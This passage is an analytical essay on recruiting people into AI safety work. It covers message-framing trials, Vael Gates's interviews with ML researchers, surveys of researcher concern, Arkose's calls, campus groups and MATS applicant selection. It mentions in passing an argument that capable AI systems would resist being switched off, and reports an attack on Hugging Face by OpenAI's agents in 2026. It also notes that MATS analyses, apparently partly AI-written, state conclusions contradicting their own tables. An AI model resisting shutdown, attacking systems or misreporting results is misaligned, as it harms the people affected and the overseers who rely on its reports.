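An optional task of that kind could help detect fatalism. If a frightening message made people more certain of the danger but less willing to do the task, they might have concluded that nothing they did mattered. A survey that measured only beliefs would make the same message look successful. In an AI experiment, the task could be an hour-long exercise in testing a model, which would bring the measure a little closer to safety research.

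### A trial that followed careers

None of these experiments followed people into jobs, and attitudes are a weak substitute for career choice. A trial that did follow them could vary how students are invited to a course. Some months beforehand, a university would ask its students about their skills, career plans and opinions on several technologies, including AI. Organisers would then send each student one of three invitations, chosen at random, presenting AI safety as an effort to prevent a likely catastrophe, as a technical problem or as a question of public policy. All three would contain the same facts and the same link.

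The earlier survey would show whether the doom invitation attracted students who were already more afraid of AI than those who enrolled after the technical invitation, or whether it made students more afraid. Judges who did not know which invitation an applicant had received could grade a short test task to see whether one invitation attracted more capable people. The organisers would contact everyone again after one and three years, including those who never enrolled or dropped out, to ask what work they were doing and how anxious they felt about AI.

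If 1% of students enrol under one frame and 1.3% under another, such a trial must send each invitation to about 20,000 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one student in a thousand goes on to work in the field, detecting the same proportional difference in jobs would take about 200,000 students per invitation.

A course provider would need far fewer people to measure how framing affects later employment if it randomised the framing of the first session among those already enrolled. About one in seven BlueDot participants now works in the field. Detecting a rise from 14% to 18% would take about 1,300 people per frame, or 3,900 for three frames. At BlueDot's average rate since 2021, enrolling that many would take nearly three years. This smaller trial would show how each frame affects whether people stay, but it would miss people put off by an alarming invitation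 before they enrolled. The large mailing could measure that effect using only enrolment figures, which would be available within weeks.

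## Persuading machine learning researchers one by one

Messages about jobs and children do well with the public, but they give machine learning researchers nothing to work on. Recruiters mostly approach these researchers directly, through interviews, private calls, workshops, grants and papers written in the style of the field's conferences.

Recruiters approach machine learning academics individually mainly because these researchers already know how to run experiments and publish the results. They could contribute within months, while most students need years. A professor who takes up a safety problem can also supervise several doctoral students working on it, which matters in a field short of senior people. Academics also give the subject credibility, since colleagues who would ignore a stranger's warning may listen to someone whose papers they cite.

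### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitations offered payment for an interview about how active researchers saw AI and its future, and did not mention AI safety.

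The interviewees had therefore not signed up to hear about catastrophe, unlike the people who went to Soares's talk at Harvard. But Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought the sample leaned towards friendly people with time to spare and people who wanted the money. Thirty-eight of the 97 interviewees were doctoral students and only three were full professors, so the interviews provide little evidence about the people who supervise the most students.

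Gates first asked each researcher whether and when AI systems might be able to do every human job, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gates then made two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, an instruction nobody knows how to express as a mathematical objective. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

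About three-quarters of the researchers said during the conversation that AGI would arrive. Just over half accepted the first argument at some point, though many of them also raised objections. Some expected engineers to solve such problems during normal development, or thought testing would catch them. Others pointed out that humans often have bad aims too.

Gates also asked some of them whether they would work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that recruiters should offer researchers concrete projects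 close to their current work, since few will abandon their research programme because of a philosophical argument.

### Changed beliefs and changed work

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. In the replies, 51% said yes to "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", and 15% said the interview had caused them to take new actions in their work. If all 82 answered both questions, those percentages represent about 42 and 12 people.

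With a reply rate of 95%, people who ignored the email can't have distorted the result much. The first question is weak, though, because a researcher who found the arguments poor and became more sceptical could also truthfully answer yes. The study also had no comparison group of researchers whom Gates had not interviewed, some of whom would have changed their minds over the same months.

The second question is closer to what a recruiter wants to know, but a new action might be anything from reading a paper to starting a project. None of the people who reported one had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research, which Gates found strange. This may be chance. If stated interest had nothing to do with later action, a random 12 of the 97 would include none of the 13 interested people about one time in six. Either way, enthusiasm in the interview did not predict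 what people did afterwards. Gates did not report how many of the 97 had moved into safety research.

The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether the researcher had said during the interview that it had changed their mind (a rank correlation of 0.49). Neither their expectations about AGI nor their initial sympathy for the arguments helped to predict it. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. This is weak support for concentrating on elite departments, because agreement with the arguments did not predict who would be affected. Gates also compared dozens of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some such correlations would appear by chance.

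### What researchers like to read

In December 2022 Gates and Collin Burns published a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. They asked 28 randomly chosen authors from leading machine learning conferences to rate introductions to AI safety on a seven-point scale for how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. The combined ratings gave this order:

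1. Jacob Steinhardt, the opening posts of "More Is Different for AI"
2. Vael Gates, a talk on researchers' views of AI
3. Sam Bowman, an essay urging language researchers to take up AI safety
4. John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, a talk on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith, on existential risk from power-seeking AI

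Researchers tended to prefer technical texts by other machine learning researchers. The last three texts were popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought highly of them, but respondents complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and too much emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

Readers of the study pointed out that nobody had asked whether the texts changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment, and researchers may have liked them because they contained little to dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and continue their career as before, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Gates's talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second, which is the main reason to doubt that directness alone put people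 off. The talk did have an advantage, though, because it reported what researchers like those in the audience had said and so could answer their objections.

Another reader suspected that the ratings followed the authors' reputations more than their arguments, and suggested swapping the names on the texts. That would have been a good test, but Gates doubted they had the time, money or access to enough researchers to run it. Respondents also knew that Gates, who was paying them, had given one of the talks, though Gates thought they seemed happy to criticise. With 28 respondents, the large gap between the top and bottom of the list is more reliable than the order in the middle.

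### The objection to gentler texts

A text that doesn't mention existential risk may lead researchers to work on the wrong problems. Someone who has read only that large models behave unpredictably might decide to make image classifiers more reliable. That is useful, but companies have their own reasons to pay for it. If such work is a tenth as relevant to preventing catastrophe, the text must recruit ten people to have the same effect as a text that discusses existential risk and recruits one.

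How often this happens depends on whether researchers need to think about catastrophe to do useful safety work. They may not if someone else has already defined the problem. For example, a specialist in interpreting models can look for signs that a model is hiding its aims without holding any view about human extinction. Papers that set out open problems in the field's own terms, such as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, rely on this division of labour. It works less well for professors, who choose problems for themselves and their students.

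Some readers of the pilot study thought a gentle text could be a first step. Researchers who then spend a year thinking about nearby topics might be more open to the stronger argument, or arrive at it unaided. Another reader was alarmed by this and wanted safety advocates to choose arguments because they are true, since the same methods can make false claims persuasive. The two positions are compatible as long as the first text is accurate and its author does not hide their beliefs. Nobody has followed researchers for a year after they read a gentle text to find out whether they come to accept the stronger argument.

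### What researchers worry about

Gates did this work before most of the public debate about AI and extinction, including the May 2023 public statement on extinction risk. Two surveys are more recent, and people often quote one of them as proof that researchers are not worried.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run by University College London. The team listed 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and respondents were not paid. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The 5,318 people who finished were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed were 4.3%.

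People quote the figure that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk. It comes from a free-text question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories and put 3.4% of them, or about 126, under existential risk. The figure is correct, but it only measures how many researchers put existential risk first. It would not include someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone but worries most about fraud because it is already happening.

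Even the most common worry on this measure, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Alignment and control took 4.0%, and three other categories (advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and loss of human agency) together took 4.6%. These four categories and existential risk add up to at most 12%, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, calls the result a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but also writes that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because more people had named control or alignment.

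Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about agreement instead. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded, for 111 respondents in all. About ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded his study. The surveys' wording explains much of the apparent difference in their results.

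| Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Balance of AI's risks and benefits | 9% say the risks are greater |
| Field | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agree |
| Field | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agree |
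| Field | "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% agree |

The safety researchers in the sample do not account for the 77%, because even if all of them agreed, about three-quarters of the other respondents did too. But 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. It is easy to agree that one's profession should be concerned about something, and doing so does not commit anyone to working on it.

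Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation is only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who were already worried had more reason to read about the subject.

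Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, a comparison of final ratings alone would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, so it could easily have missed a smaller real effect. Five minutes of reading is also a much weaker test of persuasion than an hour's conversation with Gates.

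Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their responses in mid-2024, and Field published in January 2025. In 2022, some of the researchers who turned Gates down said they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems before they took an interest, so the attack may have changed some minds.

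### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that turned the interviews into a recruiting service. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 machine learning professionals a week, many of whom had published at leading conferences, and invited them to book a call. On the call, staff explained the risks, described safety research close to the person's own work, and told them about jobs and funding. With professors, Arkose stressed that safety was a serious field where papers could get into top conferences and projects could get funded.

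Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, for an average of 37 minutes, and 96% of them had only one call. Just over half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of the total, assuming the call did nothing for the others. In an earlier count, the most common estimate was one to three months. Arkose judged that 46% of the people whose calls came from the emails had known nothing about AI safety.

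Ratings given minutes after a friendly call are poor evidence of its effect on someone's career. Arkose also sent people a form six months after their call. By the time of one of its funding applications, Arkose had spoken to 223 people, some too recently to have received the form, and 12 had returned it. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done.

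The application put the cost at about $1,000 a call. At that price, the 223 calls would have cost $223,000, or about $74,000 for each of the three people known to have done new research. The true cost was probably higher. Arkose had received $683,000 in 2023, which it expected to last until May or June 2025, and a further grant of $10,000. If it spent all of that on the 311 calls, each cost about $2,200, though some of the money paid for its website and for setting up the organisation. But people who didn't return the form may also have changed their work, so the three could be most of the effect or a small part of it.

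A reader asked Arkose whether it had tracked career changes or publications, and Arkose replied that data privacy made it hard to share individual successes. But publications are public, so someone with the list of names could count how many of the 311 have since published on AI safety and report the total without identifying anyone. They could compare it with the number among similar authors from the same conferences who never received an invitation. People who accept a call are probably more interested to begin with, so the difference would overstate the effect of the calls, but it would be more informative than ratings.

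Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise more money. Funders gave it little or no explanation, but its staff guessed that one reason was the risk that a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off. They had earlier listed other ways the project could fail, including that a single call may be too little to change someone's research direction in mid-career and that they might run out of people to email. The reply rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates. Arkose attributed this partly to having already contacted the most promising people and partly to the time difference between Britain and the United States. The calls do not seem to have got worse, although Brook's background was in medicine and neuroscience. Among people who gave feedback, 76% of Brook's and 79% of Gates's said the call had accelerated their involvement.

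### Workshops and grants

At a workshop, academics can hear about several research problems and meet people already working on them. Gates later took charge of the content of such events at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, according to its staff profile, *Vael Gates*. The Center for AI Safety's high estimate for a NeurIPS workshop depends on a guess about how much the workshop changes what people do next.

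Grants can change what researchers work on without changing what they believe. A professor with no strong views about extinction may apply a good method to a safety problem if someone pays for a doctoral student. In 2025 Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months, and invited applications even from people who had barely thought about the topics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

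Academics may describe the work they already do as safety research to get grants. AISI's fund asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but usually only the applicant knows whether that is true. Coefficient Giving writes that it has seen many researchers switch into safety and produce impactful work. It is well placed to know, but "many" might mean thirty or three hundred, and some of them would have switched anyway. Professors may also go back to their old topics when their grants end. Checking what former grantees publish two years later would show how often this happens.

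### How far one-to-one persuasion can go

One proposal was to do this on a much larger scale, recruiting every researcher working to make AI more powerful until someone solves alignment. A critic replied that more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019 alone and that, counting engineers, there were hundreds of thousands of people to persuade. Talking to them all would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours from people who could be doing safety research. Several leading researchers had also spent dozens of hours engaging with the arguments and remained unconvinced, and most researchers have well-paid, interesting and respected jobs to lose. They might also find an organised campaign of private conversations strange or even unethical.

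The critic also questioned whether taking people away from capabilities work has much value in itself. If progress in each kind of research is logarithmic, so that every doubling of effort brings the same gain, then one person joining or leaving a group matters less the larger the group is. With 1,000 people in safety and 100,000 in capabilities, a researcher who moves across raises safety effort by 0.1% and lowers capabilities effort by 0.001%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety researcher, so recruiting a physicist or a new graduate with the same skills would help about as much.

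A supporter of the plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people, at a few companies and top universities, do the most to advance AI. If so, the two groups are about the same size, and persuading one of those people to switch would count roughly twice as much as recruiting an equally able outsider, if nobody replaced them. But companies that can pay enough would probably replace them quickly, and the typical author who answers a recruiter's email is unlikely to be one of the thousand. The case for persuading most academics therefore depends on their ability, whom they can teach, and whether recruiters could find the same ability more cheaply among people who have not yet chosen a subject.

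## Recruiting students at elite universities

Students are natural candidates for recruitment because they have not yet committed to a research subject and one organiser can reach hundreds of them on a single campus. Field-builders have approached them mainly through student clubs, many of which began at a few famous universities. People disagree about whether the effort should stay concentrated there.

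### How a student group recruits

In 2022 a few Harvard students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team to encourage undergraduates to take up technical careers in the field. Three months later it had a little over 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering such a career. Later that year, organisers turned a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students into two large organisations within three months. The Harvard group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), has around 95 members, including some from the law and business schools. The MIT group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), reports more than 300 active members, while MIT's directory of student groups lists 127. MAIA also admits people from outside MIT, which may explain the gap, but membership figures allow only rough comparisons between groups.

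Both groups begin with an introductory course. MAIA's runs for two hours a week over eight weeks, in small cohorts with free food, and requires no background in AI. AISST, the Harvard group, offers separate technical and policy versions, and opened both to people elsewhere in *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online*. The groups call these courses fellowships, though they are closer to a seminar than to a research programme like MATS.

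Students who finish the course can apply for membership, which includes 24-hour access to an office. Every semester the two groups also take members and recent course graduates on a weekend retreat with professors and with researchers from organisations such as Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. These retreats can lead directly to jobs. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* profiles a student named Max, who went to a similar retreat in California. A researcher he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks instead of the three days he had planned, and the job led to an internship at Redwood. By the time he graduated, someone he met during the internship had offered him a job.

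In HAIST and MAIA's *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers wrote that the 2022 expansion had taken nearly full-time attention from several of them. They also acknowledged that many MIT students had dropped out of the programme, perhaps because it started too late in the semester, and that focusing on beginners had left too little for experienced members.

### How many groups there are, and who pays

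In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Kairos was supporting 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries by autumn 2025, and more than 100 organisers a semester by summer 2026. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds to start new groups, counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities in 2026.

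80,000 Hours warns that student groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. The *Post* named New York University as a campus with a group in 2023, but the Seeding Initiative now includes it among 36 priority universities where it hopes to find a founder. The earlier group may have folded when its organisers graduated.

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2023, the *Post* reported that undergraduate leaders could earn up to $80,000 a year from it, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and that their groups could spend up to another $100,000 a year. In October 2024, it recommended a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for supporting groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, and in July 2025 it handed over the funding of AI safety groups altogether.

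Under the new terms in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group gets $500 to start, and organisers then draft a budget with an experienced mentor, who also advises them in regular calls. Kairos promised to fund groups at about the same level as before, but it mentioned personal stipends only for selected graduate students. In summer 2026 Kairos announced a further $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. That sum also covers workshops and SPAR, a remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors.

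### The case for concentrating on a few universities

Few people can lead a good discussion of AI safety, and few researchers will give up a weekend for a retreat, so supporters of recruiting at elite universities want to use that time where it will achieve the most. Top universities have a higher proportion of able students and more machine learning professors to supervise them. They may also have enough interested students for a group to outlive its founders, and their graduates more often reach posts where they can hire people or advise governments. These advantages multiply. If a campus has twice as many able students in the audience, keeps 1.5 times the share of them and gives each 1.5 times the chance of an influential post, an hour of a researcher's time there produces 4.5 times as many people in influential posts.

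That calculation uses invented numbers, and the evidence for its parts varies in quality. The best evidence on how ability clusters comes from another field, economics. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to one leading doctoral programme between 2013 and 2019 and traced where the applicants ended up. Of those with a first degree from an "Ivy Plus" university (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago), 44.4% entered a top-ten programme, compared with 20.7% of all applicants. The elite degree had a larger effect than either test scores or referees' assessments.

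The Ivy Plus advantage in admissions could reflect ability or prestige. On the quantitative section of the entrance test, Ivy Plus applicants averaged the 94th percentile and the whole pool the 92nd, a small difference compared with the gap in admissions. But nearly everyone in the pool scored close to the top, so the test could not separate the strongest applicants from the very good ones. Bai and colleagues reasoned that if an elite degree carried no information, committees would have admitted too many Ivy Plus students, who would then have done worse on the job market. Instead, Ivy Plus students were much more likely than others to become assistant professors in top-ten departments. Bai and colleagues concluded that they could not reject the idea that committees use information efficiently and fairly, since Ivy Plus students had already passed one demanding selection at 18.

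This does not establish that committees are fair. The departments that hire professors may favour the same universities as the committees that admit students, and success on the job market would then reflect that shared preference. Bai and colleagues say that the goals of the two groups seem to be correlated and that they cannot judge from their data whether the process is good.

By their figures, a recruiter who visited only Ivy Plus campuses would miss most of the successful applicants. Ivy Plus applicants made up 9.5% of the pool, or about 600 people, and about 267 of them entered top-ten programmes. The other 1,042 successful applicants, four out of five, had studied elsewhere. About 18% of applicants from other universities succeeded, less than half the Ivy Plus rate. An organiser with only one evening should therefore still go to an Ivy Plus campus, but one trying to find most of the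 able people has to visit other universities too.

Machine learning faculty are also concentrated at certain universities, though not always the most prestigious ones. Gabriel Mukobi, an organiser at Stanford, told the *Post* in 2023 that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley, a public university where younger professors worked on alignment.

The argument from minimum size may favour large universities as much as selective ones. Suppose a group needs 20 interested students to fill its reading groups and find next year's leaders. A selective university with 10,000 students has enough if one in 500 is interested, and a state university with 40,000 has enough if one in 2,000 is. A small college could fall short even if its students are very able. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts related questions, and 19 answered. Most wanted separate student groups for AI safety and effective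 altruism at the top 20 universities but were unsure about the top 100. Separate groups make sense only where there are enough students for both. However, most of the respondents were people whom staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism already knew.

The evidence that students influence one another is fairly strong, though it isn't specific to elite universities. University groups were the most common answer in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences, but the published results do not identify the universities. Adam Kaufman made most of his close friends in the Harvard reading group. Catherine Brewer became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends she had met through a group at Oxford. Before Harvard had a formal AI safety group, Gabriel Wu joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity. A group like that could meet at many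 universities. Ryan Kidd of MATS helped organise an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland.

MIT AI Alignment lists members and alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it doesn't say how many went to these places or how many went into finance.

Even if the whole argument holds, it describes the average return on funding at an elite university, while a funder needs to know the return on the next dollar. When Harvard had no group, the first reading group there could reach every interested student. Now that Harvard's group has an office, 95 members and two introductory courses, more money may mainly reach students who would have joined anyway. A first group at Ohio State, which is on the Seeding Initiative's list, would start with students nobody has approached.

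### Objections to the elite focus

Critics say that elite recruitment misses able people, and the economics data support them. The Seeding Initiative estimates that about 200,000 students attend top-30 US universities that have no AI safety group. It initially worked only in the US because its organisers had little capacity and knew American campuses best. It now accepts leads from abroad, but a student in Lagos or Jakarta who would make an excellent researcher is still unlikely to hear from it soon.

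Another objection is that recruiters mistake wealth for ability. Bai and colleagues note that test requirements lead people to pay for preparation, which affects both who gets in and how society is stratified. Wealth can also decide who runs a student group, since a student who needs an evening job can't work on the group nearly full-time. One argument for the $80,000 salaries that critics found extravagant is that they let students without family money become organisers. A programme that pays only some graduate students may save money but end up with richer undergraduate leaders. No group appears to have published data on its members' family backgrounds, so the size of this effect is unknown.

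The most serious criticism is that donors and students who already share a worldview end up setting the field's agenda. The *Post* reported that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to two Stanford teachers, the epidemiologist Steve Luby and the historian of technology Paul Edwards, to launch an initiative on existential risk. It also supported student groups there and elsewhere. When Mukobi announced Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, he drew it as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising moving up through the trunk. To protect the group's reputation, he planned to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His caution is understandable because a clumsy approach can put a professor off for good. But it also meant students would first hear the arguments from one another, without the people on campus best able to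 find mistakes in them.

Edwards similarly criticized the online forums where students read and comment on research. Authors revise their posts in response to comments, which works a little like peer review, but he thought this process excluded academic experts and created "a kind of alternate universe". Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said the movement had "hijacked" a conversation that should be about present harms such as racist mortgage algorithms.

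Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the fullest academic account in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace it through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the community behind these decisions is also shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. They argue that the community's members have spread so widely through industry, universities and policy organisations that their ideas will keep influencing the debate.

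They show how such influence could work, but measuring it would require knowing what the same people would have believed and done without the community. Mukobi cared mainly about animal welfare and found the extinction theory hard to believe until he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, so the club seems to have helped change his mind. But by his account, rapid progress in AI during 2022 also made the warnings look prescient, and that progress would have happened without the club.

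Organisers and funders have replied to some of these criticisms. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a strong response, but said the foundation had chosen the theoretical risks because others neglected them as speculative, much as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. Luby thought nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried about AI. Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat, but had come to think there should be room for AI safety. He also told the *Post* that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment as an ordinary class in Stanford's computer science department. That partly answers his own objection, because a class in the department gets the scrutiny that the student seminar avoided.

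Others would reduce insularity by changing how the community works. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to document their work and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can check claims that now rest heavily on trust and reputation. These rules would help even if all recruits came from elite universities, but they would not help able students elsewhere.

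### Recruiting beyond the usual universities

Georgia Tech, a public university outside the Ivy Plus group, has had an AI safety group since 2022. Georgia Tech reports that more than 70 students take part in the group's introductory programme each semester and that members published 13 papers at top conferences in two years. In its review of 2025–26, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative lists members who went on to MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship and the state legislature. The list is much like MAIA's and also omits how many people went to each. Georgia Tech is a leading engineering school, so its success doesn't show that a group would do as well at an average university.

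The Seeding Initiative assumes that many campuses already have a student capable of founding a group who has never considered it or has been deterred by the demands. Founders usually work alone, and they have to speak in public, become known as "the AI safety person" and find a lot of time. The initiative plans to search for such students, advise them and have experienced organisers do some of the early work. Its priority list includes Duke, Pennsylvania, Texas A&M, Brigham Young and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. It started in summer 2026 and has not yet published results.

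Remote programmes do not have to choose between campuses. BlueDot's online courses have the best-known record, with nearly 1,000 alumni in the field. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says that many of the new applications are weaker but that the number of strong ones has also risen. Many applicants say recent events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, prompted their interest. If strong students now apply because of the news, a campus group adds less than it did when few people had heard of the subject.

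Kairos has nevertheless decided to spend more on campus groups, because students are moving into the work faster than it expected. It first thought its most promising participants would need one to three years to make a difference, and it now estimates five to nine months. Under the Center for AI Safety's 20% yearly discount, a year of research started that early is worth several times as much as one started after a doctorate. But Kairos's estimate applies only to perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of its group organisers. Some of them moved that fast by dropping out of university, which may be a bad decision for a student whose first job in the field doesn't last.

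A remote course can't easily reproduce a weekend retreat where a student meets a future employer. The economics data suggest that such contacts matter. The 7% of referees who wrote five or more letters produced about 31% of all letters, and referees who wrote several were more influential and better at telling strong applicants from weak ones. A student at a less prestigious university is less likely to know a referee like this. Kairos is piloting a database, Talent Commons, in which programmes can share information about promising participants with their consent. If employers search it for people they haven't heard of, it could give a remote student in another country something like the introduction a Harvard student gets at a retreat.

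### The missing comparison

The dispute is partly empirical and turns on outcomes per student and per dollar at different types of university, two measures that can favour different groups. For example, a group at an elite university might cost $150,000, teach 100 students and add five people to the field who would not otherwise have entered it, while a group at a state university might cost $40,000, teach 60 and add two. The elite group would do better per student (5% against 3.3%), but the state group would do better per dollar (five people per $100,000 against 3.3). An organiser short of good teachers would prefer the elite group, and a funder short of money would prefer the state group.

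No one seems to have published such a comparison with real numbers. Kairos comes closest. It used an AI agent to search for past participants who now work full time on AI safety, checked each one by hand and found around 80 at what it considers core organisations. It calls the figure conservative and believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of those 80. But it does not break the figure down by university or country, or say how many participants it searched for or what each programme cost. Comparing the 80 with BlueDot's 1,000 would also be unfair, because Kairos counted only people whose employers met a fairly high bar.

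Kairos could probably produce most of the table from its own records, since it knows which groups it funded and checked the 80 people one by one. Estimating how many would have entered the field anyway is harder, but the Seeding Initiative offers a way to do it. Its organisers can't approach all 36 universities at once, so they could choose the first 18 by lot. A year or two later, Kairos could count SPAR applicants from each campus. If applicants were otherwise spread evenly, an average of fifteen from the universities approached first and ten from those not yet approached would give totals of 270 and 180, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because universities vary in size, with Penn State having many times more students than Grinnell, Kairos would have to compare each campus with its own earlier numbers. Applications are only an early sign of later research, but they would show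 whether a group creates interest or attracts students who would have applied without it.

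## Picking researchers out of thousands of applicants

Students who discover AI safety through a video often fill in the same application form as students whom an organiser took to a retreat. MATS advertises its fellowship to AI safety student groups, but anyone can apply. By its own count, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who submitted the first part of the form, and about 7% of those who finished every stage got in. SPAR, the remote programme, expected to accept a little over 8% of the 6,000 applicants in its latest round. When a programme rejects more than nine in ten applicants, the value of attracting more depends on whether its selectors can tell who will do good research.

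The most detailed evidence comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 of applications to the fellowship's cohorts 6 to 10. They were done to plan the next round of selection. The pages are not on MATS's own website and list no author. They mention an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so an AI agent probably did some of the analysis and wrote some of the text.

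Some of MATS's written conclusions contradict the tables beside them. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but its table shows the share with a doctorate rising from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6 and 9, and the share with only a bachelor's degree falling from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in cohort 10, but the shares listed for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the application question was probably different. MATS also writes that connections and a stronger CV dominated alumni's survey answers about how the programme had helped. In the table, the most common answer was better research or technical skill, given by 32 people, compared with 30 for the CV and 24 for connections. The figures below come from the tables, which are more reliable than the written conclusions.

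MATS does not seem to have published these results elsewhere, but parts of them match other accounts. For cohort 8, which ran in summer 2025, the analysis includes 1,454 completed applications and 106 fellows with mentor ratings. That is 7.3%, close to the 7% that MATS gave separately. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who got in for autumn 2026, describes much the same sequence of stages.

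### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

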